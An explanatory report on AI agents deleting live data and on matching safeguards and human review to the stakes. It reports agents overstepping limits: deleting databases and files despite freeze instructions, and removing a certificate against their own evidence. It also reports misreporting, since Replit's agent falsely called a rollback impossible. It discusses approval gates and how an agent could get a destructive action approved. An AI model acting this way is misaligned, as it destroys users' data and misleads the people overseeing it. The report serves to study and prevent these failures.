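In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from a user's descriptions. The agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had told it to freeze all changes (Fortune, 2025). It then told him he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version.

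In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent had wrongly called a rollback impossible and that the rollback had then worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among those a rollback reverses. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, explains that Replit restores code and data to the same moment, so the two still match.

The Stack also doubts that this was a live system, since Lemkin had built it quickly to test the product. The deletion may therefore have mattered less than the headlines suggested. But the false statement about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and started again from scratch, he would have lost data he could have restored.

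### The deleted television series

The third case is a reported deletion that may not have involved AI. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the edit. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026).

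Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim but also reported TV4's finding that "the human factor" was to blame. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found that a person had deleted the series by mistake, that no AI was involved and that a backup had failed. TV4 has an interest in protecting its reputation, but human error and a failed backup also reflect badly on it. Its programme director spoke on the record too, so TV4's account is better supported for now.

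The raw footage survived. Prada (2026) reports in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that editors have to cut every episode again and that TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

| | PocketOS | Replit | *The Challenge Sverige* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | A token for the whole Railway account | The live database | The server with the finished edit (disputed) |
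| Check before the action | Written rules | An instruction to freeze changes | None reported |
| State of backups | Ordinary ones deleted with the data, off-site copy intact | Earlier versions intact | Failed |
| Time to recovery | About two days for the full data | Short, once Lemkin tried the rollback | Months, by editing again |
| Residue | A Saturday of missing bookings and manual work | Lemkin's time and trust | The original edit, and the cost of redoing it |

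### What separated recovery from permanent loss?

PocketOS and Lemkin recovered their data because the deletion left a recent copy intact. The television company had no working copy of its edit. The size of the deletions does not explain the difference, since all three were close to total.

People also need to know that the copy exists. Lemkin's agent told him it did not. At PocketOS, the deletion command made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

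One kind of backup does not protect against every kind of deletion, so a smaller deletion can be harder to repair than a larger one. In a post on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the owner of a children's science education business asked for the same help as PocketOS after a command erased data inside the business's live database. Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway's own safeguards cover, while the business still had its volume but had lost the data in it.

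Recovery can also be partial. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only some of the data.

These explanations are based on a few cases that made the news. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, which is a more useful number. But Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the risk, and its collection leaves out errors that caused no damage.

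Public reports can misrepresent how often an AI agent's deletions are permanent. As an invented example, suppose agents wrongly delete 1,000 databases in a year and the owners recover 900 of them. If 1% of the recoveries and 30% of the permanent losses become public, there will be 9 reports of recovery and 30 of permanent loss. A reader relying on these reports would conclude that 77% of the deletions are permanent, when the true figure is 10%. Reports could also understate the share of permanent losses, because a company that has permanently lost its customers' data has a strong reason to keep quiet.

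Reports can also preserve an early version of events. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Anyone who counts permanent losses from such entries would probably include PocketOS, and might include the Swedish series as an AI incident.

Incident reports are good evidence that a failure can happen, such as one command deleting a database along with its backups, but poor evidence of how often it happens or how often people recover. Hosting companies could estimate these rates better from their own records. Railway, for example, could count how many deletions its customers undo, and compare deletions made by agents with those made by people.

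### Which safeguards would have helped?

| Safeguard | How it works | Effect in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test system | The agent works on a version with no route to live data | Would have stopped Replit's agent. PocketOS had one, but the token reached beyond it |
| Narrow credentials | A token allows only what the task needs | A token that could only change domains could not have deleted PocketOS's volume |
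| Trial run | The system lists what a command would change, without running it | Could have shown that PocketOS's volume held live data |
| Gradual release | A change reaches a few users before the rest | Little help against a single deletion |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted data stays recoverable for a set time | Crane could have undone the deletion within minutes |
| Backups out of reach | The agent's credentials do not work on the copies | Saved PocketOS's data. A working backup would have saved the Swedish edit |

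Railway already had two of these safeguards, but only on some routes into its system. Someone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind, while the same command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway also lets users collect changes and review them together before any take effect, but the agent's direct command bypassed this too. Safeguards on the screens people use offer little protection against agents, which often send commands straight to the underlying system. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and to the backups.

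Forty-eight hours would have been more than enough for PocketOS, whose customers used the database every day, but could be too short for an archive that people rarely open.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token's excessive access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that it offers tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but he admitted that the website did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

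A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the agent, but PocketOS needed this token to manage its domains, which probably required access to the live environment. PocketOS therefore needed to limit what the token could do, as well as which project or environment it could reach. Railway recommends connecting agents through a service that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, so that there is no permanent token on the computer for an agent to find.

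After Lemkin's case, Replit began separating test data from live data automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent cannot modify the live database and has access only to a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval.

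Publishing still carries some risk. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm the rename, Replit treats the old column as deleted and drops its data. But the user now faces this question only when publishing, and may well read it more carefully than if it were one of dozens of requests that day.

**Trial runs and confirmations.** A trial run helps only if someone acts on the result. PocketOS's agent could have looked up what the volume contained but didn't, so the check would have happened only if the hosting company had required it. Even then, an agent confident in its guess might have skimmed the result.

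Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Asking the user to type the volume's name would not be enough, because an agent can type it too. A text message would probably have stopped this deletion, which Crane had never requested, but owners who receive many such messages could develop approval fatigue.

Gradual release is a useful safeguard against errors that spread through many users. If an agent sets a wrong price for 10,000 customers and the company shows it to 1% of them first, only 100 people see the error at first, and the company can fix it before the rest do. Gradual release doesn't help when a command deletes a single database, because the deletion can't be limited to a small share of users first.

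A speed limit does a similar job when an agent deletes many separate items. In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted a developer's 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another one. Deleting a folder that seems small can therefore erase files somewhere else. At about 470 files a second, a person who needed 30 seconds to notice and react would have lost about 14,000 files. If the software had paused after the first 100 deletions to ask whether to continue, the developer could have limited the loss to 100 files.

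A backup can fail because it is in the wrong place, like PocketOS's, or because it doesn't work, like the television company's. It can also be too old. A company that backs up once a day loses 12 hours of data on average when it has to use the latest copy, whereas PocketOS's usable backup was three months old. Occasionally restoring a copy to a test system would reveal all three problems before an emergency, and would show staff how to restore data and how long it takes.

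### A check on whether commands are valid

The safeguards above limit what an agent's command can do, and software can also inspect each command before it runs. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker for shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to operate a computer. It checks whether a command is correctly formed, names a program that exists, and uses options that the program accepts.

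The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One-fifth were valid, and Althoubi had made the rest invalid by introducing errors. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from checking options, because the checker relies on each program's help text and some help texts are incomplete. When it issued no warnings about the most ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. Each check typically took less than three thousandths of a second.

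Real agents issue far fewer invalid commands than this. If 10 in every 1,000 commands were invalid, the checker would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 99 false alarms (69 in the quieter version). Its first two questions alone caught half the errors in the test with no false alarms. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command that fails either question and only warning the agent about a doubtful option.

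The checker's bigger limitation is that it tests only whether a command is valid. PocketOS's agent sent a valid command with a valid token, so the command would have passed. Many invalid commands would do no harm even without the checker, because the computer rejects them with an error message the agent can read.

Althoubi's second experiment deals with errors that give no such warning. For example, an agent reads a file and plans to replace lines 40 to 52, but a colleague adds a line at the top before the agent makes the edit. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines and appears to succeed. In the tests, a shift of one line caused this silent damage in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced and required an exact match never changed the wrong place. If the text had changed, the edit failed and the agent could try again.

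A cautious version that also accepted close matches, but refused unclear ones, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. However, it carried out only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a looser method. The cautious version is often the better choice for a live system, where a refused edit means a retry but a wrong one could break the service.

### A gate on irreversible actions

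The second test concerns valid commands that an agent should not run. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a fault. This could easily happen by accident in a live system, for example when a colleague notices a problem and guesses the cause incorrectly.

The researchers built 365 tasks. In each one, the work was correct despite an accusation that it was wrong. The agent could see records that supported the work, but the facts that would disprove the accusation were on a system it could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. They then simulated what would happen next, such as customers connecting to a website, and counted a run as damaging if anything failed.

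In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. There was no replacement, so removing the certificate would stop secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway.

Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent caused damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 caused damage in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the evidence for keeping the work. Better reasoning about the facts would not have been enough to prevent those errors, because the agent had reasoned correctly and then acted against its own reasoning.

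Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent programs.

| Remedy | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Written rule: present new evidence before undoing finished work | 13.2% |
| Gate: block destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% |
| Gate that closes only when the agent seems to be accepting a false accusation | 10.8% |

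The gate on irreversible actions cut the damage by about 72%. The written rule did almost as well, which is surprising because agents ignored written instructions in the PocketOS and Replit incidents. The rule in the experiment described exactly the situation the agents were about to face, while PocketOS's rule was about Git. An instruction that works most of the time can still fail when a mistake would do serious harm, and 13.2% is a high failure rate for actions that could take a website offline.

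The gate's own failure rate is not much lower. It accepts evidence that the agent cites, so an agent that misreads a record could presumably use that record to get a destructive action approved. The gate also has to recognise an action as destructive. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion as an ordinary web request, which a gate that looks only for familiar deletion commands could miss.

Every accusation in these tests was false, so an agent that never changed anything would have scored perfectly. When a colleague's accusation is true, the same gate could delay a necessary repair, and the experiment does not measure how often. An operator considering such a gate for a live system could test it with a mixture of true and false accusations, and count both the damage it prevents and the repairs it delays.

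## How can checks and authority be matched to the stakes?

A check that delays every database deletion may be worthwhile, but the same check on meeting summaries would waste people's time. A company that uses AI in many ways therefore has to decide which checks each use needs. Safety engineers made similar decisions about ordinary software long before AI agents existed.

### Grading software by harm and control

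The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades most hazards by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. For software, the standard replaces likelihood with the amount of control the software has. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which sets out the standard, explains that the chance of a single software function failing is hard to determine and can't come from past data.

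| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that someone or something else must complete | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only gives an operator information | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

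The level determines how much work the developer must do. At level 1, the developer analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and tests safety in depth. Level 2 leaves out the code analysis, and level 3 also leaves out the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires none of this work. Software that opens a gas valve by itself, where a mistake could kill someone before anyone can react, is at level 1. Software that only shows the operator a pressure reading could be at level 3.

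The grades set the minimum work needed to determine the risk and, as the Department of Defense points out, do not measure the risk itself.

A company would have to change the thresholds before using this table for AI. It classes an accident as catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and as negligible if it would cost less than $100,000 and seriously hurt nobody. The $300,000 database deletion in the earlier invented example would count only as marginal, although it could bankrupt a small firm.

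The standard also ranks safety measures by how well they work. Removing the hazard is best, then changing the design to make an accident rarer or less severe, then adding a device that interrupts an accident, then adding a warning. Procedures and training come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone where an accident could be critical or catastrophic. For an AI agent, taking away its permission to delete removes the hazard, while telling it not to delete is closer to a procedure. Summer Yue and PocketOS both relied on written instructions while their agents could delete.

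### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Many manufacturers and hospitals rank risks with *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which a team lists the ways a process could fail. The team traditionally scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen* describes how a hospital team used this method for tissue samples sent to a laboratory during surgery.

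Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of two equally frequent failures that get the same score when their ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection are multiplied. One can kill a customer but is usually caught before shipment (10 × 8 × 3 = 240). The other is a minor annoyance that inspectors hardly ever catch (3 × 8 × 10 = 240).

The same error rate can lead to very different losses. In a made-up example, an AI system gets the dose wrong in 1% of letters to patients and misspells a name in 1% of newsletters. Reviewers catch 90% of the wrong doses, and nobody checks the newsletters. Out of 1,000 of each, one wrong dose and ten misspelled names get through. If a wrong dose costs $1 million on average and a misspelled name costs $10, the expected losses are $1 million and $100.

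*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains that multiplying the scores has no clear meaning because they are ranks, not amounts. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The car industry dropped the multiplied score from its handbook in 2019, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*. The new handbook uses a table that assigns each combination of scores one of three priorities and gives severity the most weight.

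A company that can estimate its error rates and losses, even roughly, should multiply those estimates rather than multiplying ranks. If it can't, a table that puts severity first is safer than a single score.

### Do agents adjust when the stakes change?

Tests of whether agents take more care before permanent actions have given mixed results. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of conditions by changing one of six features of a situation at a time: how harmful the action's direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can check the action first, and whether it can be undone. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer runs video-editing software in the original version and an intensive care monitor in the changed one.

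The researchers built 1,249 test items from 157 records of agents at work. Each item stopped at a decision point, and 20 models wrote the next step. Three AI judges rated each step as safe or unsafe. Such ratings are imperfect. In a check on 84 steps, a panel of five AI judges agreed with people 79% of the time.

Of 86 cases in which an agent had originally acted safely, 45 became unsafe when nobody could check the action before it took effect. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but only 14 of 78 became unsafe when the action instead affected more people or things.

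In one case, models at first did not send customers' personal data to an outsider, but they did once the user had authorised it in advance and was no longer available. The advance authorisation may have mattered as much as the user's absence, so this case doesn't show the effect of oversight alone.

If the result holds more widely, removing an approval step lowers the catch rate in the loss formula and may also raise the agent's error rate. A company that removes the step would then need to reduce the agent's authority too.

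The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27 to 40% when there was none. Companies might therefore prevent some errors by giving agents a safe way to do common jobs, such as an archive command for clearing out old records. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The test covers only one step, so it can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake at the next step.

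### Stating what an agent may do

The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues proposed for banks in a September 2026 draft, describes an agent in four parts: how independently it works, where it works, what it may and may not do, and which controls limit it. A shop could use the same format to state that its agent handles whole refund requests and asks for help when unsure, works only with European customers, may read orders and pay refunds but not change prices, and has a daily spending limit. A test could disprove any part of this profile, for example by showing that the agent's password also lets it change prices.

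Hsu and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from agents that only read or suggest to agents that act without approval inside limits enforced by software. At the middle level, a person approves every important action. An agent qualifies for this level only if records show that approvers really review its proposals, for example because they take time, edit some and reject others. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent is classified one level higher, whatever its settings, so that a company can't count careless approvals as a safeguard.

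The draft also sorts actions into 12 classes, mostly by how reversible they are. Judged only by its actions, an agent that reads data with full autonomy is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. This is because reading changes nothing, whereas a user who approves the transfer carelessly could send money that the bank may not get back.

Suppose the reading agent answers 10,000 questions a month, and the 1% it gets wrong cost $5 each. The expected loss is $500. Now suppose the assistant drafts 100 transfers in the same month, 1% have the wrong account number, the approver catches 60% of those, and each one missed costs $50,000. The expected loss is $20,000, even though the assistant handles far fewer tasks and a person checks every transfer.

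The comparison can also go the other way if staff use the reading agent's answers to decide on loans. If each wrong answer then costs $500, the expected loss is $50,000. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier, and their action classes leave out data leaks. A company should therefore also record who uses an agent's answers and for what purpose.

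### When oversight costs more than the agent saves

After a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, academics and government institutes, published a consensus report on managing agents. They accept that people can't approve every step of a long task, so they advise companies to decide in advance when a person steps in, based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The person might approve actions one at a time, watch the agent work, review actions in batches or use another AI to help. The company can relax the approvals as the agent proves reliable.

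The contributors based this advice largely on what developers and governments already do or recommend, and they describe the field as young. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of common practice than of what prevents harm.

Oversight can cost more than an AI system saves. Suppose a system saves $4 of staff time on each refund request. As in the earlier example, 2% of its outputs are wrong, an error that gets through costs $120, and a $3 review catches 60% of errors. Without review, errors cost an average of $2.40 per request, so the company gains $1.60. Reviewing every request cuts the cost of errors to $0.96 but adds $3, so the gain falls to $0.04. If reviews took slightly longer, reviewing every request would leave the company worse off than not using the system.

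The objection is a good argument against reviewing everything, but a much weaker one against reviewing selectively. If half of the errors are in the riskiest 10% of requests, reviewing only those costs an average of 30 cents per request and saves 72 cents. The company gains $2.02 per request, more than with full review or none. A spending limit costs almost nothing per request, however many the system handles.

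In some uses, no check the company can afford will prevent enough of the harm. The company should then leave the work to people, or let the AI prepare it without carrying it out.

### How can a company loosen checks safely?

A company can start by reviewing everything and then review less as evidence builds up, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions. The company needs to know how often the system is wrong and how many of the errors its reviewers catch.

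Organizations can plant errors to measure what share reviewers catch, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%.

A company can use a run of cases without an error to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The rate could still easily be 0.5%, which would produce 300 correct cases in a row about 22% of the time. If one of the 300 cases is wrong, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

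If reviewers catch only a share *d* of errors and find none in *n* cases, the upper limit on the plausible error rate becomes 3/(*nd*). For example, if they catch 60% of errors and find none in 300 cases, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%.

Combining this limit with the earlier break-even rule shows how many clean reviews a company needs before it can stop reviewing everything. Review stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below *r*/(*dL*), where *r* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from an error. A clean record shows that the rate is below this level once 3/(*nd*) is no greater than *r*/(*dL*), which simplifies to:

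*n* ≥ 3*L*/*r*

The catch rate cancels out, because a weaker reviewer provides less evidence but is also worth less to keep. For refunds with *L* = $120 and *r* = $3, the company needs 120 clean reviews. If an error costs $7,000, it needs 7,000. (This assumes that reviewers catch costly errors as often as cheap ones.)

After that, the company can check a random sample. Staff should not choose the cases, because they might pick easy ones to check. If the sample contains too many errors, full review should resume.

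A clean record applies only to the system that produced it, so the count restarts when the system changes. Suppose a company has 3,000 clean cases and then switches to a new model. After 100 clean cases with the new model, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3%. Combining the two records would give a limit of about 0.1%, but most of that evidence concerns a model the company no longer uses.

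A new tool or credential can matter just as much. If an agent has only had read access, thousands of cases without a problem don't show what it will do with permission to delete. The company may not know that something has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that a provider can update a model without the customer changing anything, so the customer ends up relying on out-of-date tests. When many agents share a platform, one change can affect them all. Hsu and colleagues would treat such a change as voiding the profile of every agent that relies on the platform's controls.

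A restart doesn't have to mean repeating every test. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 7,200 agent runs to examine whether each of two new gates would be safe. The gates would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. The records alone couldn't show whether either gate was safe, because the agent had never faced a refusal. Rerunning only the runs that each gate would have interrupted gave the right decision on both, with half as many calls to the agent as a full live test. A company can make such reruns possible by saving the state of its test system at important points.

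### One AI system with three uses

Suppose an online shop uses one AI system to summarise customers' messages for staff, pay refunds and prepare changes to its database. In each use, 2% of the outputs are wrong. All the figures here are invented.

| | Internal summary | Customer refund | Database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reads messages and writes only to a notes field | Pays up to $250 per order and $1,500 a day, and can't refuse a claim | Prepares the change and tries it on a copy, with no access to the live database |
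| Review before effect | None | A person decides on larger refunds and possible refusals | An engineer approves the exact command after seeing what it did to the copy |
| Review after effect | A small random sample each month | A random sample of payments each week | An automatic count of records before and after |
| Recovery | Staff rewrite the note from the original message | Payments wait an hour, and the shop absorbs small losses after that | A recent backup that the system can't reach, with regular restore tests |

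A wrong summary wastes about $8 of a colleague's time. In a month with 1,000 summaries, errors cost $160, while reviewing every summary at $3 each would cost $3,000. The shop therefore skips the review and links each summary to its original message. It uses the monthly sample to find repeated faults, such as the system misreading every message from one country.

The shop lets the system issue refunds without review up to $250, the break-even loss given earlier, assuming that a $3 review catches 60% of errors and that a wrong refund costs the amount paid. The limit applies to the total refunded on each order, because the system could otherwise misread one $400 claim as two $200 claims and pay both without review.

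The daily limit guards against a fault that makes the system approve every claim, since each payment could be small while the total grew quickly. A person handles possible refusals because wrong refusals often go unnoticed.

The shop makes ten database changes a month. A bad one costs $7,000 if the backup works and $300,000 if it doesn't. An engineer's review costs $100 and catches 60% of errors. If the backup always worked, each review would save $84 on average, less than it costs. If one backup in ten fails, the average loss from an error rises to $36,300, and each review saves about $436.

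So the shop should keep the engineer's review unless it can make its backups far more reliable. By the rule above, it would need about 1,089 clean reviews before dropping this check, which would take nine years at ten changes a month. The model will have been updated many times by then, and each update could restart the count. The shop can gather enough evidence to give the AI more freedom over refunds within months, but it may never gather enough for rare, high-stakes actions. Those need limits and backups that work even when the AI is wrong.

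The law can override these calculations. For instance, if the same system assessed customers' credit, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules could apply from December 2027.

### When safe steps combine into a harmful one

Suppose a customer writes, "Please do not close my account. I only want a refund for the broken kettle." The summary drops the "not". The system correctly pays the $35 refund, which is below the limit. It then prepares a command to delete her account and tries it on the copy, where the command removes one customer record. The engineer sees that the command matches the summary and approves it. The customer loses her order history and the proof of purchase she needs for her other warranties.

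Each step passed its own check. The shop left summaries unreviewed because it assumed that an error would cost only $8, which was true while only colleagues read the summaries. Once the system uses summaries to change the database, a summary error can cost as much as a bad database change. The simplest remedy is to show the engineer the customer's original message.

Several agents can also do things together that none of them can do alone. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, a second that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. They recommend recording what the group can do and testing the group as a whole.

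Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest mapping which agents depend on which others, so that when one fails its tests, the software stops every agent that uses its output. In their simulation of 17 agents, when one failed, the software stopped the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. The software was designed to do this, so the simulation doesn't show how errors spread in real companies. But even a simple list of dependencies would have shown the shop that its database changes relied on summaries nobody checked.
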